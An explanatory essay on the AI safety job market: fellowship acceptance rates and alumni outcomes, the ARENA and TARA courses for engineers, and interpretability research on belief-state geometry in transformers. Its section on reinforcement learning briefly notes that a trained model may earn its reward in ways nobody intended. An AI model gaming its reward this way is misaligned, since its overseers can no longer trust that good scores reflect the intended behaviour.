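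The movement is no longer shrinking. About 40 per cent fewer people answered its survey in 2024 than in 2022, but the Centre for Effective Altruism has since reported growth of 20 to 25 per cent in a year at every level of involvement, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. Applications to MATS rose much faster than that between its last two cohorts. Unless effective altruists have become much keener to apply, most of the extra applicants must have come from outside the movement. Effective altruists may be keener, since 80,000 Hours has been steering more of its readers towards AI. The easier application form may also explain some of the rise.

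The movement's share of first-time applicants is probably falling, but its influence on hiring is likely to last longer because the people who give referrals entered the field years ago. MATS may already be able to check the claim about applicants. The link in its message to the linguists included a tag identifying the mailing list, so MATS can presumably count how many applicants came through each channel and how many of those it admitted. It doesn't seem to have published the counts.

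## Students and recent graduates after a fellowship

AI safety fellowships last a few months, and fellows then need something else to do. Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of them will want a job in the field.

Her estimate is hard to check because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* doesn't name the programmes she counted or explain how she reached the total. The estimate presumably comes from the same research as her acceptance rates of below 3 per cent. She said in May 2026 that this research was coming soon, but she doesn't seem to have published it since. Her companion post, *Hiring landscape in AI safety*, links to a list of other people's public sources.

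Zurek's total of 2,250 may include large part-time programmes whose participants keep their jobs or stay in their degrees, in which case far fewer than 2,250 people will be looking for work. MATS has moved to three fellowships a year, which would produce 360 people if each had 120 fellows. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, had 38 places in 2025. Reaching 2,250 would take about 50 more programmes of Pivotal's size, though Zurek may have found that many.

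Fellowship places used to be much easier to get. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022. By summer 2025 the rate was 4.3 per cent, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage, according to the forum comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, Pivotal roughly guesses that acceptance rates across the field have been fairly steady for the last two years because programmes have added places as interest grew. Pivotal had only 15 places in 2024.

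Applying can also take a lot of time. One unsuccessful applicant to MATS's winter 2026 programme recorded spending 22 hours on the application, 13 of them on forms for individual streams (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025).

### How experienced the entrants are

The programmes' formal requirements are low. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, accepts applicants ranging from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and many of its participants have no research experience. The Anthropic Fellows Program requires strong Python skills but not a doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, according to a USC Viterbi careers notice, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Before its first cohort, Anthropic said it was "just as interested" in newcomers with exceptional technical ability as in people who knew the field.

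MATS doesn't require machine-learning experience. The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, asks for slightly more. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists strong Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, though some mentors want advanced knowledge and research taste.

| Programme | Length | Approximate hours of work | Minimum for technical applicants |
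|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | 65 to 260 | A relevant background |
| MATS | 12 weeks | 480 | Strong reasoning and research potential |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | 700 | Strong Python |
| Astra | 5 months | 870 | Strong Python, basic machine learning and AI safety |

The hours for full-time programmes are based on an assumed 40-hour week. An Astra fellow may get more than ten times as much practice as someone who spends five hours a week on SPAR, although both can list a "research fellowship" on their CVs.

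Fellowships with low entry requirements still admit many people with advanced degrees. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 40 per cent had a master's degree as their highest qualification and 20 per cent had a doctorate. Some may have earned these degrees after the fellowship, but they also got in when there was less competition. One researcher in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, who competed for the same kind of place as new graduates, has a doctorate in AI alignment and had already completed fellowships at LASR and MATS.

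Repeat fellows like him are still a minority. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 12.4 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand. Some fellows had probably left a less prestigious programme off their profile, so the real share may be higher.

### What became of earlier fellows

The oldest follow-up is the 2024 survey of MATS alumni. Of the 72 respondents, 49 per cent had a job or internship in AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) or control (limiting the harm they can do if they don't). Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person was working on making AI more capable.

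The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of about 157 alumni. About 56 respondents, or 78 per cent, had told MATS that they were working on alignment, with or without an employer. The share among all alumni would be 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents were doing such work and 90 per cent if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely. The reported 78 per cent is probably too high, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it.

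MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows who continued their research for four months after the main programme in early 2024. About five months after they finished, eleven were working full-time on AI safety. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing a doctorate and three had no job. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS couldn't identify anyone who had clearly planned to do so and succeeded.

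These candidates were strong enough to pass a second selection to stay on. In an earlier survey of 16 of them, at least 60 per cent were already worried about their technical readiness and about lab posts that required three to five years of engineering experience. Three unemployed people out of 18 is too few to estimate a rate, but their cases show that someone can spend a year completing both parts of the largest fellowship and still not have a job offer at the end.

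MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but the employment figures are almost certainly wrong. MATS's unsigned analysis of the survey includes a table of 106 respondents. The table puts all 18 members of one group at a frontier lab and 94 per cent of them at an AI safety organisation. It also puts all four respondents from the 2024 extension at frontier labs, where the earlier follow-up had found almost nobody. A few people may have moved, but a mistake in the coding is more likely. The accompanying text puts a lower share of respondents, from 50 to over 80 per cent, at an AI safety organisation.

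Even a correct table would be too early for many of them. About a third of the 106 were in the summer 2025 cohort, so when the survey went out they had only just finished the main programme, or may still have been in it.

Thirty-two alumni said better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 said a stronger CV, 24 the people they had met, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Fellowships apparently help people get jobs partly by giving them credentials, and that advantage shrinks as more applicants have the same fellowships on their CVs.

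MATS advertises that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. It repeated this figure in 2026, along with the claim that 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field. The 80 per cent figure may not come from a survey. In 2024 MATS said it was researching each alumnus's employer because the survey data were incomplete, a method that would avoid most non-response bias.

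Clay also arrived at about 80 per cent for the nine fellowships he studied. He calls this result preliminary because he used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who worked in AI safety. He thinks only a third to a half of all alumni mention the fellowship on LinkedIn and so appear in his data. People who have moved to another field may well leave it out. The data also include some current fellows, who naturally still work in AI safety.

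Other programmes report similar success. Constellation says that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Anthropic says that it hired over 35 per cent of the fellows from its past cohorts for full-time safety work. That is a high rate for a single employer, and it fits what hiring managers told MATS about trusting people they have already worked with. A programme run by an employer with vacancies may therefore improve a fellow's job prospects much more than other programmes do, though Anthropic probably also chose fellows it thought it might hire.

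Zurek doubts that much more than 80 per cent of fellows stay across all fellowships, and sees several reasons why the share might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. All these figures also describe people who finished when there were fewer fellows to compete with.

### How many fellows could the field employ?

Suppose 2,250 people finish a fellowship in 2026 and 80 per cent of them, or 1,800, look for a job in AI safety. Suppose also that each job-seeker needs a supervisor, and that each supervisor can take on two new people a year.

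1,800 ÷ 2 = 900 supervisors

The table compares the result with McAleese's count of 600 technical staff, which includes beginners. That count was probably too low, so the table also compares the result with a more generous figure of 2,000.

| New people per supervisor | Supervisors needed | As a share of 600 technical staff | As a share of a field of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 150% | 45% |
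| 3 | 600 | 100% | 30% |
| 4 | 450 | 75% | 23% |

If a quarter of those 2,000 people could supervise someone, there would be 500 supervisors. They could take 1,000 fellows at two each, or 1,500 at three. Every fellow would find a place only if each supervisor took four, which is a lot of beginners to supervise while also doing research.

The example may exaggerate the problem, because some fellows will return to a degree or a job, and 11 per cent of the people in Clay's data went on to another fellowship. If only 900 people look for work, the field needs half as many supervisors. But the example assumes that each recruit can work independently after a year. If recruits need supervision for two or three years, a supervisor who takes on two people every year will soon be looking after four or six.

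The field may run out of posts before it runs out of supervisors. At the 21 per cent annual growth that McAleese fitted, 600 technical staff would increase by 126. Even a field of 2,000 that grew by 40 per cent would add only 800 posts, and experienced applicants would take some of those. (People who leave also free up posts, but probably not a thousand of them.)

This makes the advertised retention rate a poor forecast for 2026. Keeping 80 per cent of 2,250 fellows in AI safety would require the field to take in 1,800 people in a year, unless a large share of them became doctoral students, independent researchers or fellows again. The 10 per cent rate of co-founding start-ups can't simply be applied to 2026 either, because it would mean 225 founders a year, while Zurek guesses that new AI safety organisations number in the low tens each year.

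### Changes that might help juniors

The employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 proposed several changes to fellowships. None would directly create jobs, but some would help employers choose among fellows, and others would reduce the supervision fellows need.

Longer trials would give employers more evidence of whether a fellow can work alone. MATS's four-month extension is a fair test of this, since mentors are less involved by then. But a mentor who keeps each fellow for six months instead of three can take only half as many in a year. The 2024 extension also suggests that extra time alone isn't enough. About three-quarters of those fellows published their research in some form, yet many still struggled to find the job they wanted.

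Four-week work trials would let employers try more candidates than a 12-week fellowship does, but would show less about each one. The fourfold or fivefold increase that employers hoped for is optimistic. Only three trials fit into 12 weeks, so to reach it supervisors would also have to watch more people at once. A month is probably long enough to show whether someone writes decent code and communicates well, but it is unlikely to show whether they can work independently if three months often don't. Short trials would also favour people who already know an employer's tools over those who learn quickly, and anyone with a job would have to take a month off for a chance of an offer. The trials seem most useful as a last step before hiring, for a few candidates whom an employer already likes.

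Structured references from mentors would be the easiest change. But a reference is informative only if the reader knows how the mentor rates other people. With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, a typical MATS mentor sees one fellow per cohort, so it would take years to learn which mentors rate generously. Mentors also want their fellows to succeed, so MATS would have to collect a form for every fellow, including those who did badly. MATS's past ratings tended to reflect one overall impression, and a form with more categories may not fix that.

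Practice in a large shared codebase would teach skills that many fellows lack. Those on the 2024 extension had trouble storing experimental results and managing software within a team, and often had to work things out by trial and error. Code reviews would also leave a record that an employer could inspect. However, an ordinary software job teaches the same skills for longer and pays a salary. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. The practice would still be worthwhile for a graduate without such a job, though it won't be enough for jobs that ask for three to five years of experience.

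The references look like the best of these changes to start with, because they take little effort and address the uncertainty that makes employers so cautious. Supervised practice on shared code would do more to reduce the help a new hire needs, but someone experienced has to review the code.

Other proposals concern rejected applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examined rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, even though many applicants must have taken its courses already. The post suggests that programmes refer applicants they narrowly rejected directly to each other. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes giving strong candidates who are turned down a detailed letter of recommendation, so that the next programme doesn't have to assess them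 from scratch. Either would save time and spare good applicants some discouragement. But if programmes also used these referrals to fill more places, more fellows would be looking for jobs.

### Is it bad to train more people than the field can hire?

There is a reasonable case for training more people than the field has jobs for. Nobody can reliably tell from an application who will become a good researcher, so a field that trained only as many people as it had jobs would hire some poor researchers and miss some very good ones. Fellows are also paid. Astra pays $8,400 a month, and MATS will pay $6,400 from January 2027. In the 2024 survey, 68 per cent of MATS alumni had published alignment research, and many thought they might not have published it without the programme.

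Some fellows will become the senior people the field is short of. A fellow who can't find a job now could spend four years as a machine-learning engineer and return with the experience labs ask for. Others will found organisations and hire people. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the fellowship.

Not everyone in AI safety is convinced that it helps when fellows take their skills elsewhere. Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of the former fellows in his data worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. A reader of his post asked how many of them were helping to make models more capable, since that could offset some of a fellowship's benefit.

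The argument against the surplus is mostly about what people give up to enter the field. One MATS alumnus had been applying for suitable AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt whether it was worthwhile. Another had strained their relationship with their doctoral supervisor by taking time away to do unrelated work. Some fellows on the 2024 extension felt they were taking large personal and professional risks to enter the field, and those from outside the United States often also worried about visas.

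Whether a fellowship was a waste therefore depends largely on what else the fellow could have done. A student who spends a summer on research and returns to her degree has lost very little, even if the fellowship never leads to a job, but someone who left a secure job, or who needs a new one to stay in the country, may have lost a lot. Applicants now mostly see the 80 per cent figure. Programmes could reduce the harm by also telling them how many recent fellows found paid work within a year, and reporting separately how many didn't answer the survey.

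The argument about future seniors is harder to judge because there seem to be no figures on how many fellows leave for industry and later come back. Clay says his data could show retention after one, two and three years, and he has offered the data to other researchers.

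## Software engineers retraining at the ARENA course

Many fellows struggle with the software side of research. Professional software engineers can build reliable programs, but most have never trained a model. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, appealed for software engineers on the company's behalf in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other organisations felt the same.

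OpenAI had released GPT-3, a surprisingly capable language model, the year before. Experiments on such models needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to work with programs that large.

Jones suggested that engineers test themselves by asking whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. Programmers submit such changes as "pull requests", which the library's maintainers review before accepting. He wrote in a note to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, that this was "what all our research reduces to".

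Jones didn't insist on machine-learning experience. All of Anthropic's engineers had been great software engineers before they moved into AI safety, but several had little or no experience in areas such as numerical computing or reading machine-learning papers. When a developer who knew almost no machine learning asked how far he was from being ready, Jones guessed that someone who knew the right mathematics would need a few months of full-time study.

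Some readers still felt shut out. One had more than five years' experience as an average engineer and wanted to know how to become the kind Jones was looking for. A self-taught web developer had spent four frustrating years trying to get into the field. Redwood Research had just received 500 applications for a machine-learning bootcamp with 30 places. Jones had meant to publish the appeal together with advice on how to reach his standard, but found the advice much harder to write than he expected.

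Jones's appeal is now a poor guide to what Anthropic wants. In recent adverts for alignment researchers, the company also asks for some experience of empirical AI research, and labs fill many production jobs with engineers they already employ. But Jones's readers were asking how a working programmer can learn enough machine learning to be useful, and ARENA tries to teach them that much in five weeks.

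### What an engineer brings and lacks

A good software engineer can find her way around a large program that other people wrote, change one part without breaking the rest, and write automatic tests that catch mistakes early. Research teams need all of these skills. An experiment may involve hundreds of runs on many machines, and she can build tools that restart crashed runs and record every setting so that a colleague can repeat the work later.

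A software engineer may have to revise her mathematics and learn a new vocabulary, which she can do from books. It is harder to learn how to diagnose a model that runs without errors but learns the wrong thing. In ordinary software, somebody has usually decided what the correct output is, so a test can check for it. But nobody knows in advance what score a new model should get, so an engineer can take the result of a mistake for a discovery.

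Suppose the engineer trains a small model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A colleague has written 2,000 requests, half of them harmful, and used a language model to reword each four times, making 10,000 in total. The engineer shuffles them, trains the model on 8,000 and tests it on the remaining 2,000. The model classifies 97 per cent of the test requests correctly.

Nothing seems wrong. No request appears twice, the model's error fell smoothly during training, and all her automatic tests pass. But every test request has four close relatives in the data, and each of those had an 80 per cent chance of ending up in the training set. The chance that none of them did is roughly:

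0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

Only about 3 of the 2,000 test requests are really new to the model. It can get nearly all the others right by matching them to requests it has already seen, without learning what makes a request harmful.

To find the fault, the engineer has to distrust a result she was hoping for. She can check it by giving each original request a random label, giving its four rewordings the same label, and training the model again. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the model should score about 50 per cent on a sound test. If it still scores 90 per cent, it must be recognising other versions of the requests it was trained on.

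She can easily fix this by keeping all five versions of a request together, either in the training set or in the test set. The score might then drop to 70 per cent. If the model is equally accurate on harmful and harmless requests, it misses 30 attacks in every 100, rather than the 3 suggested by the first test. She can then use her old skills to write a check that stops any future run with the same leak.

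### What ARENA teaches

ARENA's ninth course is scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026 (ARENA, 2026). Its optional first week covers the basics of neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. Participants learn PyTorch and backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each of a network's internal numbers contributed to its error, and try out different training settings. This fills the most basic gap for software engineers, who need to know what a normal training run looks like to recognise when something is wrong.

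The second week is about transformers, the networks used in most language models. Participants build a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then study what happens inside such models. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal activity contains particular information. Such tools help an engineer investigate what a model has learned, which a test score can't show. However, a probe is also a trained classifier, so it can have the same kind of leak as the cyberattack filter. The week is very full, and some participants in summer 2026 told ARENA that they and others had got through only about half of the material.

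The third week covers reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding it for good results. The reward may depend on people's preferences or on an automatic check of the answer. Engineers are used to programs that do what the code specifies, but here the code specifies only the reward, and the model may earn it in a way nobody intended. The summer 2026 participants estimated that they would have needed 3.3 weeks to learn this material on their own, longer than for any other part of the course.

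In the fourth week, participants create a multiple-choice evaluation and run it on current models with Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation library. They also build and test AI agents. Much of the programming will be familiar to software engineers, and participants thought they could have learned the week's material alone in 1.3 weeks. This week is also the natural time to learn how to spot a misleading score. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance, so ARENA may be weakest at teaching the skill engineers most need to learn.

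All participants spend the last week on a project, usually an attempt to reproduce a published result. This is good practice in diagnosis, because a participant whose result differs from the published one knows there is something to explain. Several people in the summer 2026 group wanted more time for the project.

For most of the course, participants program in pairs and can ask an instructor for help when they get stuck. They probably learn faster this way, but they get little practice solving problems alone, and employers want people who need very little guidance.

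ARENA updates its material often. After the winter 2026 course, it added exercises on linear probes, AI control and misaligned models. Programming with AI agents was among the new topics the summer participants requested most often, and the AI Security Institute already expects its engineers to have this skill.

### Who took the course in 2025 and 2026

ARENA isn't meant for beginners. In spring 2025, it chose 33 of about 350 applicants, mainly based on their Python skills and how likely they were to work in AI safety instead of general AI development. In summer 2026 it chose 35 of 571, so the acceptance rate fell from about 9 to 6 per cent. Every participant fills in a survey before the course and another on the last day, when ARENA counts job offers.

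| Course | Participants | Software engineers | Other large groups | Confirmed full-time safety jobs on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 4 | 11 with doctorates or studying for them; 8 alignment researchers | 8 on 30 May 2025, mostly arranged before the course |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 6 | 7 bachelor's or master's students; 4 current or recent doctoral students | 4 on 3 October 2025 |
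| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 7 | 7 current or recent doctoral students; 6 bachelor's or master's students | None reported on 6 February 2026; 4 people in hiring processes |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 1 | 8 doctoral students; 8 from AI safety jobs or fellowships | 6 on 26 June 2026, all arranged before the course |

The groups in the first row may overlap, and the last row leaves out one person who quit partway through.

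Of the 110 participants, 18 (16 per cent) were working as software engineers. Including everyone with at least a year's professional software engineering experience raises this to 22. ARENA describes its earlier intakes as weighted towards mid-career software engineers, but even in the winter 2026 group they made up only about a quarter.

By summer 2026, most ARENA participants were academics or already in AI safety, even though the course teaches engineering. Twelve of that summer's 26 participants had a doctorate or were studying for one, including some from neuroscience and particle physics. In 2024, 13 per cent of participants had a doctorate, but that figure excludes people still studying for one. ARENA doesn't publish its applicants' occupations, so it's unclear whether fewer engineers applied or more of them lost out to academics.

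Practical obstacles may also keep engineers away. An employed engineer would have to take five weeks off, probably without pay, and ARENA doesn't pay participants for their time. ARENA advertises mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list, so an engineer who doesn't already follow the field could easily miss it.

### How much participants learned

Participants rate their own skills out of 10 before and after the course. These are the average scores:

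| Skill | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 5.0 to 7.4 | 5.1 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

(The autumn 2025 report gives two sets of starting scores. The table uses the ones from its week-by-week results, because the others match the spring group's scores exactly and are probably left over from the previous report.)

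The improvement is large and very similar each time. Participants surely learn a lot in five weeks of full-time practice, but what a self-rating of 7 means is much less clear, because they rate their confidence just after completing exercises with an instructor nearby.

Participants' understanding of the rating scale can also change as they learn. Some people in the autumn 2025 group realised during the course that they had known less at the start than they thought, so their first ratings were too high and the recorded gain is too small. In summer 2026, most participants thought they had rated themselves about right, but a significant minority had rated themselves too low, which makes the recorded gain too large. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much.

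ARENA could measure the skill directly by testing participants before and after the course on similar training runs, each with a hidden fault such as the leak in the cyberattack example. It could then report how many found the fault and how long they took. It could also break the results down by occupation. The published averages combine software engineers with everyone else, so readers can't tell whether engineers learn more or less than, say, physicists.

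The job figures show little about whether the course helps people get hired. All six jobs in summer 2026 and most of the eight in spring 2025 were already arranged when the course began. Some of those people came because the material would help them in their new jobs, which is a sensible use of ARENA. Two summer participants were in hiring processes that began because they were at ARENA or in the office where it takes place. Any effect on hiring would mostly appear later, though. ARENA names Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers, but doesn't say how many alumni work there or how many found no job in the field.

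Even a good follow-up would need a comparison group, because people who pass a coding test and an interview and then spend five weeks on a course might well have found a way into AI safety without it. ARENA could compare its participants with the applicants it narrowly rejected, a year after each course. The summer 2026 round had more than 500 applicants, so there should be plenty of narrowly rejected ones to contact.

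### The same material on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time programme for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for a month. It uses ARENA's material with permission. TARA ran its pilot in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with a full day of teaching on each of 14 Saturdays. It chose 21 of 46 applicants without interviewing them, and 19 finished. They included full-time software engineers, students and academic researchers, but TARA doesn't give the number in each group.

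TARA's Saturday sessions totalled 105 hours, including breaks. Participants also studied for almost three and a half hours a week outside the project phase, bringing the total to about 140 hours, compared with roughly 200 for ARENA's five full-time weeks. TARA saved time by leaving out reinforcement learning, although several participants wanted it. The omission is unfortunate for engineers, since all four ARENA groups thought they would have needed about three weeks to learn the subject on their own.

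The 19 people who finished TARA put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8 per cent on average, and nine put it at 30 per cent or less. If they were right, about eight would have finished without TARA, and the course helped another 11 finish. But people who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate how well they would have managed without it. The comparison is also imperfect because the full ARENA curriculum includes reinforcement learning, which TARA skipped.

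Still, the timetable and the company of other participants plausibly matter more than the teaching. The exercises are free online, and many people presumably start them and give up. A summer 2026 participant at ARENA wrote that its main benefit was not faster learning but that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". TARA provides much of that at an average cost of 899 Australian dollars per person, although volunteers did some of the work and later courses will probably cost more.

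Unlike ARENA, TARA has published a count of what its graduates did within a year. TARA (2026) reports that nine of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 (60 per cent) had found a fellowship or an AI safety role. If all 15 were from the pilot, four of the 19 finishers are missing, and the true share would be between 47 per cent, if none of the four had found anything, and 68 per cent, if all had. That is encouraging for a course that people fit around their jobs, but the count combines fellowships with jobs and has no comparison group, and three of the roles that graduates had found by the end of the pilot were part-time.

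TARA has grown quickly since then. It kept the Saturday format for 2026 and, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes*, accepted about 75 people in six cities for the year's first course. Results for a group of that size would be much more informative, especially if TARA reported them separately for software engineers.

### What five weeks can supply

Five weeks is enough to learn the main tools and vocabulary and complete a small experiment. This fits reasonably well with Jones's guess of a few months, since each of the four groups thought that learning ARENA's material on their own would take 9 to 11 weeks. An experienced engineer may need little more before applying to employers such as FAR.AI, which welcomes software engineers who want to change fields.

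The course also introduces participants to people in the field, which matters because many employers rely on referrals. ARENA is held in a shared office in London, where participants eat lunch with researchers from several AI safety organisations. In autumn 2025, 14 of 26 respondents said personal connections were among the most valuable things they had gained, while 11 mentioned machine-learning skills. In summer 2026, 18 of 26 mentioned skills and 12 mentioned connections.

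Five weeks is too short to learn how to run a research project without help. The exercises tell participants which problem to solve, and only the last week gives them much freedom. Engineers learn to diagnose models by running many experiments that go wrong in different ways, and research taste takes even longer to develop. A web developer with a year's experience will still have only a year of professional software experience after ARENA, so the course won't make them the kind of engineer Jones was asking for.

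A good next step for him might be to contribute to software that safety researchers already use. Several of TARA's pilot participants did this for their final projects, some by adding tests to Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, and others by working on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what happens inside models. Maintainers normally review each change, so a contributor gets feedback from experienced people and a public record that employers can check. Contributing is also a modest version of the test that Jones proposed in 2021. TARA says three participants found part-time AI safety work directly because of their projects, but doesn't say which projects.

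## Mathematicians and physicists in empirical research

Mathematicians and physicists entering AI safety usually understand what the numbers inside a model mean but have to learn how to build programs, while software engineers have the opposite problem. Mathematicians and physicists can use their linear algebra and probability straight away, because a neural network is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications with simple steps in between, and a language model's output is a list of probabilities. Physicists are also used to approximating a messy system with a simple one that they can solve exactly, and to stating how far off a measurement might be. Their knowledge of particular physical systems is rarely useful.

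Software practice transfers less well. A theorist may have written only short scripts that nobody else had to read and spent a year on a single problem, whereas an empirical team works on shared code and runs experiments quickly. A proof is also finished once it is correct, while a clean, repeatable result from an experiment on a neural network can still be an artefact of the measurement method.

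### Predicting what a network should contain

One line of research uses nearly all of these skills. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The theory describes how an ideal observer's beliefs about a hidden process change as she sees more of its output.

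A simple example from the paper is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three hidden states can be called Zero, One and Random, after the digit that comes next. The observer knows the rule but not where in the cycle the process is, so she first gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose she sees a 0. The process would certainly have emitted it in state Zero, never in state One, and half the time in state Random. The two possible explanations have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the chance that the process was in Zero is 2/3. It would then have moved on to One. The remaining 1/3 is the chance that it was in Random and has moved on to Zero. Every later digit changes her belief in the same way:

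new belief = (old belief × T) ÷ probability of the digit

Here a belief is a row of three probabilities. Each digit has its own matrix T, which gives the chance of emitting that digit while moving from one state to another.

The belief contains more than a prediction of the next digit:

| Digits seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
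| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three beliefs give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the one after it, so a network that kept only the next-digit odds would predict badly one step later. Shai and colleagues expected a well-trained network to keep the whole belief, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

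Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For another process, called Mess3, the theory predicts that the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Mess3 is a demanding test because a network is unlikely to produce the right fractal by accident.

### Testing the prediction

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C generated by Mess3. At each position in a string, the network has a list of 64 numbers, its activations, in what researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every input and looked for a simple rule connecting it to the activations:

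belief ≈ W × activations + c

W is a table of 3 by 64 numbers, and c is three more numbers. Ordinary linear regression finds the values that minimize the average squared error. When the researchers plotted the beliefs this rule recovered from the activations, the predicted fractal appeared.

A regression with 195 adjustable numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers fitted it to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 80 per cent, where it did about as well. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each belonged to the wrong input, every point collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't simply a product of the network's design.

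The researchers couldn't tell from Mess3 whether the network stored whole beliefs or only next-token odds, because the two are too closely related in that process. They therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token odds. This time the beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

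The theory doesn't imply that a linear rule should work. Someone at a research hackathon built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without storing the beliefs in linear form. Researchers discovered by experiment that trained networks do store them linearly, and a mathematician couldn't have derived this from the theory.

### From toy processes to language models

The 2024 networks were tiny, their processes had only three to five hidden states, and no one had tested whether the networks used the beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues partly answered that last question in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They found that attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, carry out a restricted version of the updating rule, and they could predict its details from the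 theory.

A larger problem is that an observer of anything realistic would have far too many hidden states to track. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied a world made of five independent parts. Each part's belief has three components that add up to 1 and so needs two dimensions. A network could track every combination of the parts or track each part separately:

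Every combination: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 242 dimensions

Each part separately: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

During training, the activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with each part in its own subspace at right angles to the others. Even when the parts weren't independent, the networks represented them separately at first, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. Real language models may separate the parts less cleanly. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes subspaces that overlap and aren't at right angles.

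In September 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues published the most direct test on ordinary language models, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of the processes, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

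They also changed the activations to match a different belief, and the models' predictions shifted towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use something in this part of their activations. What they use may not be the full belief, since every belief contains the odds for the next token, and changing those odds alone might explain the shift. The researchers also chose fairly predictable processes, so the result may not hold for more complicated ones.

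### Telling a finding from an artefact

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a language model that had random weights and had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

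A statistician would spot the neuroscientists' mistake at once, and a physicist probably would too. Other mistakes are more specific to neural networks. *Dead Salmons* warns against claiming that a network uses information just because the information can be read from it. Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same network equally well. Researchers can at least compare a trained network with a randomised copy, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but a newcomer has to know that this check is needed.

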